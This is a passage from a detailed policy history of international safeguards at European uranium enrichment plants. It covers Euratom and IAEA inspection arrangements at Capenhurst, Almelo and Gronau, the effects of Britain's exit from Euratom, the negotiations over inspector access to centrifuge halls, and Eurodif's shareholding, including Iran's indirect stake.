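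Having the IAEA observe kept Euratom's inspectors in charge and spared the operators a second round of questions. But observation gave the IAEA little basis for its own conclusions. An IAEA inspector who watched a Euratom inspector weigh a cylinder could not tell whether the scale was accurate, and the Euratom inspector worked for a body that the plant's host state helped to govern. The IAEA could cite Article 3, which requires independent measurements, while Euratom could cite the Protocol.

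In September 1977, after what the European Commission called "lengthy and difficult discussions", the Community's Council approved joint teams as a way out. They were meant for the most sensitive plants, which included enrichment plants. The 1979 British rules describe how they worked:

- The inspectors treated all routine work at a plant as one task, and the team itself decided who did what.
- If a job needed more than one inspector, both bodies took part. If it needed only one, either could do it.
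- The team planned the sampling together, but each body could have samples analysed separately where required.
- Both bodies received identical copies of all the data, and each drew its own conclusion.
- Nobody was in charge, although a Euratom inspector normally passed on requests to the operator, with an IAEA inspector present if the IAEA thought it necessary.

This gave the IAEA first-hand data, which observation had not, but it did not save much of its inspectors' time. The 1979 rules estimate the effort for several model plants in man-days, each being one inspector on site for up to eight hours. They give 670 man-days a year for Euratom and 630 for the IAEA at a plant reprocessing fast-reactor fuel, 530 and 500 at a factory making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, and 50 and 48 at a graphite-moderated power station. By these estimates, the IAEA spent about 95% as much time as Euratom.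 The operator gained most, since it faced one set of inspectors instead of two. None of the published examples covers an enrichment plant.

The 1973 agreement does set a ceiling on the IAEA's routine inspections, from which a rough figure for an enrichment plant follows. Article 80 measures a plant by its effective kilograms, E, a unit that counts enriched uranium by its weight times the square of its enrichment and depleted uranium at a tiny fraction of its weight. For a plant that handles nothing above 5%, the IAEA may spend at most

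100 + 0.4 × E man-days a year.

A plant the size of Gronau, with 3.6 million SWU a year, would produce about 520 tonnes of product and 4,300 tonnes of tails a year if it made only 4.5% fuel and left tails at 0.25%. The product counts for 520,000 × 0.045², or about 1,050 effective kilograms, and the tails for 4,300,000 × 0.00005, or about 215. Their sum, E, is about 1,270, which puts the inspection ceiling at about 610 man-days a year, enough for two inspectors to be there on each of the 300 days in the agreement's working year. If the plant also handled uranium above 5%, the formula would change to 30 × √E, and the ceiling would rise to about 1,070.

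Article 78 keeps inspections to the minimum that works. The facility attachment contains an agreed estimate of the inspection effort, which is the maximum under normal conditions, and the actual effort has to be lower wherever less is enough. The estimate holds only as long as Euratom keeps sending its reports and doing its own inspections. If the IAEA thought Euratom had stopped doing its share, it could take the matter to a Liaison Committee of the two bodies, which can propose new estimates.

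In April 1992 the IAEA and the Commission went further with the New Partnership Approach. One inspector, from either body, now usually does each job, and the two bodies share instruments, laboratories and training. Each body still has to reach its own conclusion, so the IAEA has to be able to check the Euratom inspector's work, for example by reviewing data from a shared camera or sending its own sample for analysis. The IAEA gave up some direct presence so that it could send inspectors elsewhere.

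### The voluntary offer at Capenhurst

Britain is a nuclear-weapon state, so it opened Capenhurst to the IAEA voluntarily. According to *BREXATOM* (2019), a research paper on Britain's departure from Euratom, Britain was the first nuclear-weapon state to conclude a voluntary offer agreement, signed with Euratom and the IAEA in 1976 and in force from 14 August 1978. France followed with its own offer.

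The IAEA designates British sites for inspection from Britain's Facilities List. In the 1979 rules, the list has thirty entries, including "Capenhurst Works", and a note that Britain had excluded parts of some sites for national security reasons. The page for designated sites was still blank. The IAEA has since chosen to designate Urenco's centrifuge plants at Capenhurst, whereas at Almelo and Gronau it must ensure that safeguards apply.

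The IAEA's choice of British sites had one constraint. Some uranium in Britain had come from abroad under older agreements that required IAEA safeguards, and the 1976 agreement suspended those safeguards. To compensate, the IAEA had to designate enough sites to keep at least as much material of each type under safeguards as the older agreements would have covered. It did not have to be the same material, so Britain could meet a promise about foreign uranium by offering an equal quantity elsewhere for inspection.

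Britain can also withdraw sites and material from safeguards for national security reasons. Under the agreement now in force, it "may at any time make deletions" from the Facilities List but must give the IAEA advance notice (UK government, 2018). The 1979 rules required ten days' notice. Germany's right to withdraw material is narrower. Article 14 of the 1973 agreement allows a state to use uranium for a non-explosive military purpose, such as a submarine reactor, but the state must first agree an arrangement with the IAEA and promise not to make a weapon. Safeguards return as soon as the uranium goes back to peaceful use.

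This difference matters for the British plan to make submarine fuel. If Britain put a military enrichment line at Capenhurst, it could keep the line off the Facilities List without asking the IAEA or its partners. The promise in the Treaty of Almelo that Urenco will not make uranium for weapons would still bind Britain, but the IAEA would not routinely inspect the line to check that promise. Britain's partners would have to rely on British accounting and on visits under Article VII.

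### Britain joins Euratom and leaves it

By the time Britain's offer took effect in 1978, Capenhurst already had outside inspectors, because Britain had joined Euratom on 1 January 1973. From then on, Britain's civil plants had to submit the same accounts to the Commission as plants in Germany. Article XIV of the Treaty of Almelo provided for a review in that event, with amendments if they proved "necessary or desirable". Article VII could stay as it was because it refers to Euratom's procedures and Britain's own measures "as applicable in the respective territories", which covered Euratom's procedures in Britain once they applied there.

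The treaty has no matching clause for Britain leaving Euratom, but the same phrase covers that case too. Britain left both Euratom and the European Union on 31 January 2020, and Euratom's rules continued to apply until the end of that year. Since then the British measures have again been the applicable ones at Capenhurst, much as the treaty's drafters expected in 1970.

The agreements with the IAEA did need replacing, because Euratom was a party to them and could not remain one for a country it no longer covered. The UK government's *Safeguards Agreements with the IAEA* (2018) explains that Britain, Euratom and the IAEA were all parties to both the voluntary offer and a later additional protocol, which widens the IAEA's access to information and places. Britain and the IAEA signed versions without Euratom in Vienna on 7 June 2018, and these took effect on 31 December 2020. The IAEA's *Agreement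 between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021) then recorded the end of the old agreement. The new one, which the UK government (2024) published in its treaty series, still requires a facility to be both listed and designated.

Britain replaced the Commission with its national regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Urenco's British company now sends its nuclear material accounts to the regulator, whose inspectors check them. When Britain left Euratom, it committed to running a system as effective and as wide in coverage as Euratom's. The table shows who could inspect the enrichment plants at Capenhurst in each period.

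| Period | Operator's accounts go to | Compulsory inspections by | IAEA inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1972 | British government | British officials | only under older agreements |
| 1973–August 1978 | European Commission | Euratom | only under older agreements |
| August 1978–2020 | European Commission | Euratom | if Britain lists and the IAEA designates the plant |
| Since 31 December 2020 | Office for Nuclear Regulation | Office for Nuclear Regulation | if Britain lists and the IAEA designates the plant |

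Capenhurst thus lost the only foreign inspectors who could enter by right. In its *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017), the UK government called it a fundamental principle that verification is carried out by international inspectorates independent of the country. The Office for Nuclear Regulation may be as competent as Euratom, but it is British, and a future government could weaken it through ordinary legislation. The IAEA's presence at Capenhurst matters more to the Dutch and the Germans than it did before 2021, although Britain could end it by removing the plant from the list.

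The new additional protocol covers some places that the voluntary offer does not, because it has a different aim. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations* traces it to the IAEA's 1997 model protocol, which was meant to help find undeclared activities in non-nuclear-weapon states. Britain therefore declares mainly what concerns such states. In the UK government's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2024), Article 2 covers nuclear fuel cycle research that Britain funds, authorises or controls and does for or with a non-nuclear-weapon state. Britain must also report every export of listed equipment to such a state within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

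Because Germany and the Netherlands are non-nuclear-weapon states, joint centrifuge research at Capenhurst could fall under the first rule, and centrifuge parts sent from Britain to Almelo or Gronau could fall under the second. The IAEA may ask to visit declared research sites at 24 hours' notice. If Britain cannot provide access, it only has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. Britain can also ask for managed access, which lets it shield centrifuge designs as long as the IAEA can still resolve its question.

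### A cylinder from Capenhurst to South Korea

Suppose Urenco fills a standard transport cylinder with 4.5% enriched uranium at Capenhurst and sends it to Gronau to complete an order for a fuel manufacturer in South Korea. The cylinder holds about 2.3 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 1,540 kg of uranium, including about 69 kg of uranium-235. The shipment is a little less than one significant quantity of low enriched uranium, and about 3.1 effective kilograms.

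| Where the cylinder is | Who records it | Who reports it to the IAEA | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capenhurst | Urenco's British operator | Office for Nuclear Regulation | the regulator, and the IAEA at designated plants |
| Gronau | Urenco's German operator | European Commission | Euratom and the IAEA |
| South Korea | the fuel manufacturer | South Korean government | South Korean authorities and the IAEA |

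At Capenhurst, the operator weighs the full cylinder, takes a sample and enters the cylinder in the books as a batch. When the cylinder leaves for Gronau, the operator records a shipment abroad. Under Article 91 of the 1973 agreement, the two sides settle when responsibility for the uranium passes from Britain to Euratom and Germany, which can be no later than the cylinder's arrival. If the lorry drives through the Netherlands, the Dutch government does not become responsible for the uranium merely because it crosses Dutch territory. Although the Dutch government is a Urenco shareholder, it has no report to make about this cylinder.

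Euratom must also notify the IAEA of any consignment above one effective kilogram, stating what is coming, when it should arrive and when Gronau will unpack it. Article 96 lets the IAEA make ad hoc inspections of uranium entering the participating states, except for transfers within the Community. Until the end of 2020, that exception covered cylinders sent from Capenhurst. Since Britain's exit from Euratom took effect, the IAEA may check them on arrival, although Gronau does not have to delay unpacking for the inspectors. The exit also ended Euratom's inspections at Capenhurst.

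Gronau's operator then weighs the cylinder again. If Capenhurst recorded 1,540.0 kg of uranium and Gronau finds 1,539.6 kg, the operator records the 0.4 kg as a shipper/receiver difference, which inspectors may ask about. The operator reports the receipt to the Commission, which includes it in its monthly report to the IAEA. While the cylinder is at Gronau, Euratom and the IAEA can inspect it. An additional protocol in force since 2004 gives the IAEA wider access in Germany than it has in Britain.

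The Joint Committee has to approve the export before the cylinder can go to South Korea. Once the parties have concluded the contract, Euratom notifies the IAEA of the shipment, including its destination and the point at which South Korea will take responsibility. The IAEA may measure the uranium and seal the cylinder, but under Article 93 it may not delay the shipment. When South Korea takes over, safeguards under the 1973 agreement end and South Korea's own agreement with the IAEA applies.

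Other destinations would change the last step. If the customer were in France, the cylinder would stay within Euratom, and the IAEA could inspect it there only under France's voluntary offer. If the customer were in a country where the IAEA would not safeguard the uranium, as can happen in a nuclear-weapon state, Euratom would have to arrange for that country to confirm to the IAEA within three months that the transfer had taken place.

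Urenco's three shareholders stayed the same throughout the journey, and the South Korean customer may have owned the uranium from the start. The duties to report and to admit inspectors changed only when the cylinder entered a new jurisdiction.

Article 1 of the 1973 agreement covers nuclear activities on a state's own territory and also those under its "control anywhere". Germany and the Netherlands account for two thirds of the shares in the company that runs Capenhurst, but neither controls it alone, and Britain's agreements with the IAEA treat the plant as British. If a non-nuclear-weapon state owned and ran a whole plant abroad, its ownership might well count as control, and two states could then owe the IAEA reports on the same uranium. That question has not arisen at Capenhurst because ownership is split into equal thirds and the operator is British.

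## The dispute over letting inspectors into the centrifuge halls

### Why checks from outside were not enough

When the 1973 agreement took effect, Euratom and the IAEA had not settled whether inspectors could enter the cascade halls, where the centrifuges stand, and the question led to a dispute at Almelo.

A former IAEA official describes the dispute in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. His inspectors went to the plant, asked to enter, and were refused. "All hell breaks loose," he recalls. They were free to work outside, but from there they could not assure anyone that uranium had stayed in its declared use or that the plant had not enriched it too far. He was speaking long afterwards and seems to have misdated his part in the negotiations. He places it in 1985, two years after the project that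 resolved the dispute had ended. He also says he took over putting the project's results into practice, which fits 1985 better.

Nuclear material accounting supports his complaint, because the measurement error at a large plant can be larger than a serious loss. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) puts that error at 79 kg of uranium-235 in the annual balance of a plant with a capacity of 3 million SWU a year, more than three significant quantities of high enriched uranium. An annual balance would also come far too late to meet the IAEA's goal of detecting diversion of such material within one month.

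Another problem is that cylinders outside the hall contain only the uranium that the operator brought out and declared. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, a study by American laboratories, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) wrote that an inspector inside the hall might find cylinders or connections missing from the records, changes to the machines, or high enriched uranium itself. They considered ruling out high enriched uranium the most important aim of inspection.

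The governments that held the technology also worried that inspections would spread it. An inspector checking the pipes can see how big the centrifuges are, how many are in a cascade and how they connect. IAEA inspectors come from many countries and eventually return home. The theft of centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s had shown how much one person with access could take. Gordon and colleagues wrote that, if technology transfer were not an issue, the operator's only concern would be interference with its work.

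### Six governments and two inspectorates

Almelo was one case in a wider argument. In *The Past, Present, and Future Development of International Safeguards*, a Belfer Center summary of a Harvard seminar, Mark Walker, then a doctoral student at Princeton, names the disputes that had blocked progress since the 1970s. Governments disagreed about how much work inspectors should do, where they could go, and whether the IAEA should look for material and activities that a state had not declared. The United States thought that safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty should cover undeclared activities, but West Germany and Japan disagreed. Both had to accept inspections of all their civil plants, so broader safeguards would have affected them but not the United States.

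Several governments also distrusted American motives. In the late 1970s the United States had promoted the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a large study of the proliferation risks of nuclear fuel technology, and they wondered whether its real purpose was to keep enrichment and reprocessing from non-nuclear-weapon states. At first it was doubtful that these governments would even agree to discuss centrifuge plants.

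They did agree, and between 1979 and 1983 they negotiated in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The six countries were Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany, the United States, Japan and Australia, all of which had centrifuge programmes. The IAEA and Euratom also took part because their inspectors would have to carry out whatever the governments agreed.

The parties had different and sometimes mixed interests in inspections. The IAEA needed enough access to reach its own conclusion, and Euratom had a separate duty to verify the plants in its member states. The Netherlands had an operating plant that needed a facility attachment. The United States pressed hardest for the detection of undeclared production, but it also had secrets to protect at the centrifuge plant it was building in Portsmouth, Ohio. Britain and the United States would be opening their plants voluntarily.

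The project assigned the checks on nuclear material and the question of hall access to different teams of specialists. For the access team, Gordon and colleagues started with 290 combinations of possible instruments, places and aims at the Portsmouth plant, judged 84 practicable and reduced these to ten candidate strategies.

Some of the options Gordon and colleagues considered would have kept inspectors out of the hall almost entirely. Plant staff could carry a sealed radiation detector through the hall while the inspector waited outside, provided the inspector could confirm where the detector had been. Staff could also install and service fixed instruments that the inspectorate checked remotely. Gordon and colleagues warned that nobody had experience with fixed instruments run this way, and that the portable version might not be practicable. They offered no such substitute for visual inspection.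 They thought a suitable radiation instrument together with visual inspection might meet all their aims, although they had not established how well any of the strategies would work.

The technical forum succeeded partly because the participants could agree on what inspectors would do without agreeing on why. A German delegate could regard a walk through the hall as a check that the plant was operating as declared, while an American could regard it as a search for undeclared production. The final text implied a consensus on policy that did not exist. It also helped that all the participants had, or hoped to have, centrifuges to protect. All six governments, including Britain and the United States, promised to apply the agreed inspection measures to their present and future centrifuge plants, so the Germans and Japanese could accept inspectors without giving those two competitors an advantage.

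According to Walker's summary, the governments resolved hall access largely through political compromise. Specialists could estimate how much each degree of access would improve detection, but they could not decide how much secrecy to give up for it.

### What inspectors may do inside the hall

Under the 1983 approach, inspectors do most of their work outside the halls. They weigh cylinders, measure the radiation coming through the cylinder walls and send samples to a laboratory. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual pattern as either scheduled monthly visits or three to six random, short-notice visits a year. The annual check of the whole stock can take ten inspectors five working days.

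The compromise on the halls is called "limited-frequency unannounced access". *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) describes it as a right to enter the halls at two hours' notice. Routine inspections usually come with a week's notice. Two hours gives the operator time to find escorts and cover sensitive equipment, but little time to hide a large change to the plant. The number of visits can vary with each plant's facility attachment.

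Once inside, inspectors rely mostly on visual observation. They check that nobody has added places where gas could enter or leave the process, that no undocumented pipe leads out of the area, and that the declared piping is unchanged. They compare what they see with albums of photographs showing the arrangement they verified earlier. Sensitive photographs stay at the plant under joint seal, like the design documents.

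In its guidance for plant designers, the IAEA suggests fixed inspection routes that show inspectors the necessary pipes but keep the enrichment machines out of sight. It also suggests putting sampling points where inspectors can reach them and moving sensitive work elsewhere. Curtains and covers are a last resort, for when restricting access to a location does not protect the secret. This order makes sense because inspectors cannot check covered equipment and have to rely on the operator's account of what is there.

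Operators and national authorities usually do not allow IAEA cameras in the halls, so inspectors cannot see the equipment between visits. Some plants have had a continuous enrichment monitor, an instrument on a product pipe that shows only whether high enriched uranium is present. Durst and colleagues noted in 2009 that the monitor had been used little in the field.

According to Boyer and colleagues, the 1983 approach also dealt explicitly with only two of the three kinds of cheating that inspectors look for. It omitted the third, undeclared feed, which an operator could enrich to fuel level and take elsewhere for further enrichment. Detecting this would have required inspectors to search for unrecorded material, and the governments had never agreed that this was the IAEA's job.

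### The Almelo partners negotiate with each other

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany wanted to enter these talks as a bloc. Using documents released by the American, British and German governments, Walker (2017) shows in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that the three had great difficulty reconciling their positions on the main issues in the project's first year. This caused considerable tension, and they sometimes failed to agree on a common position. By late 1981 the British and the Germans feared that the Dutch would carry out their threat to conclude a facility attachment for Almelo on their own, against both partners' positions.

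The Dutch had some basis for such a threat, because the plant was on their territory and its facility attachment did not need a British or German signature. The British and the Germans could have replied that the centrifuge designs belonged to the collaboration, and that secrecy and safeguards were matters for the Joint Committee, where they had a veto. They had reason to care about the outcome, because inspectors at Almelo would see equipment that all three countries had helped to develop, and whatever the Dutch conceded would be hard to refuse later at Capenhurst and Gronau.

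Walker lists no Dutch documents among his sources, so the Dutch threat is known from the files of governments that opposed it. London and Bonn may have taken a negotiating move too seriously.

The joint project was only one cause of the delay in developing safeguards at Almelo. Walker accepts that one could blame it for hindering their efficient development, and that is partly fair. The three governments had to negotiate with each other before they could negotiate with anyone else, and sometimes this achieved nothing. But the dispute over a model approach was already more than ten years old when the project began, and the Americans, Germans and Japanese would have disagreed about undeclared activities whoever owned Almelo.

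Walker thinks the opposite case is stronger. He argues that the partnership itself had non-proliferation value and that, together with the limited access the project worked out, it offered more than the Dutch could have negotiated without their partners. The partnership did have value. A Dutch government that wanted to misuse Almelo would have had to hide this from a company in which Britain and Germany held two thirds of the shares, and it could not have exported the product without their votes. But that restraint came from the Treaty of Almelo, which would still have bound the Netherlands after it signed its own facility attachment, unless the quarrel had broken up the partnership. Walker therefore credits the negotiation with a benefit that came mostly from joint ownership.

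A separate Dutch deal might have come sooner, and perhaps on terms that inspectors liked better, but it would have covered only one plant. The joint negotiation produced an approach that six governments promised to follow, including two that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not oblige to accept inspections. For the other non-nuclear-weapon states, this was probably worth a delay of a year or two, although it is unclear from the files how long a separate deal would have taken.

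### Swipes, mailboxes and surprise visits

The IAEA has since added tools that were not part of the 1983 approach, including environmental sampling. An inspector checking the hall against photographs can see only how it looks that day, but a cloth wiped over a surface can pick up particles from earlier work. A plant that made high enriched uranium and then returned to normal would therefore still risk discovery. Sampling also suits operators worried about exposing their technology, because the particles show what the plant enriched but reveal little about how its centrifuges work.

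Sampling's one weakness is delay, because the cloth has to go to a laboratory and the results arrive after the inspector has left. Boyer and colleagues wrote that sampling would deter misuse if it were "completely effective and timely", which is a demanding condition.

To close the gap over undeclared feed, the IAEA combined random inspections with a "mailbox", an electronic record in which the operator enters each cylinder movement, generally within a day. The operator cannot change an entry afterwards, and the cylinder must then stay in an agreed place for an agreed time. Inspectors may arrive during that time, so the operator must commit to a figure before knowing whether anyone will check it. If inspectors find a cylinder that is missing from the mailbox, the operator cannot claim that it was about to make the entry.

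These methods still depend on people measuring cylinders, and larger plants require more of this work. Boyer and colleagues calculated how many measurements inspectors would need each year, under the standard 1983 approach, to have a given chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. They used a normal target of 50%, lowered to 20% for a state with an additional protocol, since the IAEA has more confidence in such states.

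| Plant capacity (SWU a year) | Cylinders in and out a year | Uncertainty in the annual uranium-235 balance | Measurements for a 50% chance | Measurements for a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 274 | 13 kg | 72 | 27 |
| 3 million | 1,644 | 79 kg | 429 | 153 |
| 9 million | 4,932 | 236 kg | about 1,280 | about 460 |

All four of Urenco's plants are larger than the middle case.

### How the approach copes with a large plant

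Surprise visits are also less effective at a large plant, because it could make a bomb's worth of material faster. Goldston and colleagues considered a plant of 4 million SWU a year, about the size of Capenhurst. They estimated that if the operator misused one eighth of it, the plant could produce 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable uranium a month. The paper does not calculate how long the IAEA would take to notice, but at that rate inspectors could meet the agency's one-month goal and still find that enough material for many weapons was missing. Goldston and colleagues added that the steps before the first significant quantity would take longer than a simple calculation suggests, though perhaps only days.

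Boyer and colleagues had already concluded that unannounced inspections could detect such production only if making one significant quantity took around 20 to 30 days, which is likely only at small plants. A short calculation shows why. If n visits fall at random through the year and the misuse lasts d days, the chance that at least one visit falls within those days is

1 − (1 − d/365)^n

With twelve visits a year, inspectors have about a 57% chance of catching a misuse that lasts 25 days while it is still going on. If the misuse lasts five days, the chance falls to about 15%, and inspectors would need about 62 visits a year to bring it back to 57%. No government agreed to anything like that many visits in 1983, and so many would defeat the purpose of limiting what inspectors see. The formula leaves out the traces that a later visit might find, so it understates a cheat's overall risk of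 being caught.

Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, returned to the problem with a model that follows a plant through time, and they also found that timely detection at large plants is a challenge. Both papers propose instruments that work without an inspector present. Goldston and colleagues describe several:

- Enrichment monitors clamp onto the pipes that serve each section of the plant and measure the gas inside. Their example plant would need 24. The IAEA was beginning to install such monitors in 2016.
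- Load cells, which are electronic scales under the cylinders, would show how much uranium enters and leaves each section. The operator shares these scales, so the IAEA does not fully control the data, and Goldston and colleagues want flow meters under IAEA seal as well.
- Verification stations would weigh each cylinder and measure its neutrons, so that it could leave the plant without waiting for an inspector. This would also benefit the operator.

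An operator can have good reasons to shut down part of a plant for maintenance, and visiting the hall each time would burden both the operator and the inspectors. Goldston and colleagues therefore suggest instruments that could show whether work in the hall is ordinary. Camera software could report changes in the piping without releasing the images, much as inspectors now compare the hall with their albums. Sensors could detect hydrogen fluoride, which forms when the process gas meets moist air. More speculatively, a robot could carry a neutron detector through the hall.

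Operators are wary of instruments that send out data, because a continuous record of a plant's performance has commercial value and may reveal technology. Goldston and colleagues propose that each device send only two bits every six hours, one showing whether it is working and the other whether a person needs to look. Boyer and colleagues discuss a similar scheme with coloured status lights, but note that inspectors who see only a green light lack the data to confirm that the system worked correctly.

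False alarms could also ruin such a system. The 24 enrichment monitors would together send 35,040 reports a year, so even an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce three or four false alarms annually. After several needless inspections of its hall, an operator would soon object, and the IAEA might begin to discount the alarms. Goldston and colleagues therefore want several independent signals to agree before the IAEA calls a two-hour visit. If the operator refused entry or inspectors found serious misuse, the IAEA's safeguards department could refer the matter to the Director General and then to the Board of Governors, which could meet within hours.

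Under this proposal, not every plant would have every instrument. The choice would depend on the plant's size, the routes by which the host state might obtain weapons material, the IAEA's existing confidence in that state and the degree of "international management and engagement". Joint ownership would therefore be one reason for lighter monitoring or a less urgent response. The IAEA's legal duties, however, do not depend on ownership.

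Some of these ideas can now be tested at Capenhurst, where Urenco (2024) announced a centre for testing verification technology and training the people who use it. Representatives of the IAEA, the three Almelo governments and the United States attended the launch. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* reported that the centre was due to be fully operational in 2025.

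In 2016 Goldston and colleagues thought there was time to improve safeguards before large centrifuge plants expanded. Urenco has since begun to expand. In October 2025 it announced another centrifuge hall at Almelo, with a capacity of 750,000 SWU a year, according to the WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues*. Monitors are cheapest to install in a new hall, and the IAEA advises designers to include them from the start because adding them later is difficult. In *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?* (2025), Goldston still calls it "very difficult" to verify that enrichment is exclusively peaceful. He suggests that adapted versions of the limits and monitoring in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran might make it possible for any state to enrich on a commercial scale.

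## Eurodif: five countries own a plant that one country runs

France stayed out of Urenco and organised its own consortium, Eurodif, around a single gaseous diffusion plant at Tricastin in the Rhône valley. The plant used French technology, and a French company ran it. The other partners bought shares and a claim on part of the enriched uranium, but they had no access to the process. Italy, for example, owned a quarter of the plant but could neither direct nor copy it. In Urenco, by contrast, each of the three governments could veto an export, and all three had rights in the centrifuge work.

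### What the partners paid for

Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explained in early 2006 that this model had advantages against proliferation. Partners who take no part in running a plant have little chance to divert uranium or learn how to enrich it. France already had nuclear weapons, so it had no need to take material secretly from a civil plant. Co-owners could also expect a more secure supply than ordinary customers, though Iran's experience later put that in doubt.

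Diffusion also made it easier to keep the partners out. Its most valuable secret is how to make the porous barrier, and a partner who learned it would still have struggled to use it because diffusion takes so much electricity. At full output the Tricastin plant needed up to 2,700 MW, about as much as three large reactors produce. Urenco's partners had more to fear from each other because their centrifuges were easier to copy on a small scale.

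Arms Control Today points out that the partners in this arrangement were poorly placed to judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in a new technology. To decide whether centrifuges would soon undercut diffusion, for example, an Italian director would have needed to know what the French process cost and how far France could still improve it. Only France knew that, and Eurodif developed no enrichment technology of its own. French law alone governed how the plant operated, and Eurodif had nothing like Urenco's Joint Committee.

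The plant was very large for its time. According to a 1978 IAEA report to the United Nations, Eurodif would start its first cascade at the end of that year and reach 10.8 million SWU a year by 1982. That is three times the present capacity of Urenco's plant at Gronau. By 2006 Eurodif was selling to almost 100 reactors around the world, and many of its customers owned no share of the plant.

### How Iran came to own a tenth

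Eurodif began in 1973 with five shareholding countries: France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Sweden withdrew in 1974, and its 10% share went to Iran in 1975, a sale that Lowry, a British specialist on proliferation, also describes. Arms Control Today incorrectly lists Iran as a founder instead of Sweden.

Iran did not hold the shares directly. It set up a joint company with the French side, Sofidif, whose full name translates as the Franco-Iranian company for uranium enrichment by gaseous diffusion. France held 60% of Sofidif and Iran 40%, and Sofidif held 25% of Eurodif. Iran's indirect share was therefore

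0.40 × 25% = 10%,

which matches what Sweden had given up. The other 15% belonged indirectly to France.

Levin and Blumkin, two analysts at the American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, listed the shares as they stood in 1977. Barzashka quotes their figures in *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, along with their warning that they did not vouch for everything they reported. The last column below divides Sofidif's quarter between its two owners.

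| Shareholder | Share of Eurodif, 1977 | Share after dividing Sofidif |
|---|---|---|
| France | 28% | 43% |
| Italy | 25% | 25% |
| Sofidif | 25% | – |
| Belgium | 11% | 11% |
| Spain | 11% | 11% |
| Iran | – | 10% |

Sofidif's 25% stake in Eurodif was too small to give Iran a blocking minority if all shareholders voted, although Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant* claims that it gave Iran one. Changing the statutes of a French public limited company requires two thirds of the votes cast, so blocking a change requires more than a third. Even under a three-quarters rule, Sofidif would have been one share short, because the other shareholders held exactly 75%.

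Iran also could not decide how Sofidif voted, because France owned most of it. If France cast Sofidif's votes along with its own, it had 28 + 25 = 53% of Eurodif, a majority on ordinary business. It needed other partners' votes only for changes that required two thirds. Italy and Belgium, with 36% together, could have blocked those changes, but Iran could not have joined them because it held its 10% through Sofidif, which France controlled. If Iran had held the same share directly, it could have voted with the other minority partners.

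Iran did have a blocking minority one level down, in Sofidif, where its 40% stake was enough to prevent changes to the statutes. The claim about Eurodif may be a confused version of that. A separate agreement could also have given Iran a veto that its shares did not, but the French Foreign Ministry mentioned no such agreement when it set out Iran's rights at a press briefing in April 2007. The ministry's French text is at the end of an Arabic news article, *حصة إيران في شركة تخصيب فرنسية وراء تصلب فابيوس* by الطيارة.

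Iran wanted a larger part in the next plant. In 1975 the partners set up a second company, Coredif, to study future demand and build another diffusion plant if the study justified one. Eurodif held 51% of Coredif, France 29% and Iran 20%. Counting the shares they held through Eurodif, of which Iran owned a tenth, Iran would have owned about 25% of the new plant and France just under 51%. The partners approved the project in principle in 1977 but never built the plant.

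### Who could check the plant

France counts as a nuclear-weapon state because it tested a bomb in 1960, but it did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until August 1992. The treaty therefore did not bind France during the plant's first thirteen years, although the other four Eurodif countries had joined by the end of 1987.

Only Euratom's inspectors had a right to enter the plant. France was a founding member of Euratom, so the operator at Tricastin had to give the European Commission the same accounts and access that Urenco gave at Capenhurst while Britain was a member. Belgium and Italy were also founding members, so they had some assurance from inspectors who did not answer to the French government. Spain gained that assurance only in 1986, when it joined the Community. Iran was not a member of Euratom and could not become one.

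Euratom's inspectors worked for the Community, and a shareholder had no right to their findings. A foreign supplier of uranium could be in a better position than a co-owner. The United States owned no part of the plant, but it had an agreement with Euratom on what happened to American material there. When an American company wanted to ship nuclear material to Tricastin, the US Department of Energy notified Euratom in advance, and Santos Bento confirmed for the Commission in *Acknowledgment of Receipt of Prior Notification* that Eurodif could lawfully receive it.

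The IAEA's role depended on France, which, like Britain, made a voluntary offer. The IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France* (1981) gives the terms of France's agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. The agreement took effect on 12 September 1981, about two years after the plant started running. Until then, the IAEA could have had rights there only under older agreements covering particular material.

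The basic mechanism is the British one: France lists facilities and can strike any of them off at any time, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect routinely. For a listed plant that it does not choose, the IAEA still receives reports, which Euratom compiles and must write in French. France also controls much of the detail:

- France and Euratom must each accept an inspector before the IAEA can appoint one.
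- The working rules for applying the agreement take effect only with France's consent.
- If France considers design information especially sensitive, it can require the IAEA to read it on French or Euratom premises.
- Any party can leave the agreement on six months' notice.

Article 14 goes further and lets France withdraw uranium from the agreement as long as it informs the other two parties first. The IAEA's task is to confirm that no material has left civil use except as the agreement allows. If France had announced that it was moving some of Eurodif's product to a military programme, the inspectors would have had no breach to report.

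The IAEA could send many inspectors to a plant it selected. Article 80 sets the upper limit with the same formula as the agreement for the non-nuclear-weapon states. On the assumptions that gave about 610 inspection days a year for Gronau, the limit for a plant of 10.8 million SWU is about 1,620. The IAEA made no routine inspections of plants it did not select.

The agreement gives no role to the states that owned Eurodif with France. Under Article 90, inspection results go only to France and Euratom. Article 6 bars the IAEA from sharing what it learns with any other state, except for what members of its Board of Governors need for their work. An Italian governor might therefore have seen information about a French plant, but because of the Board seat, not Italy's shares. Under the agreement, the other owners could not ask for an inspection, see the plant's accounts or object if France took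 the plant off the list.

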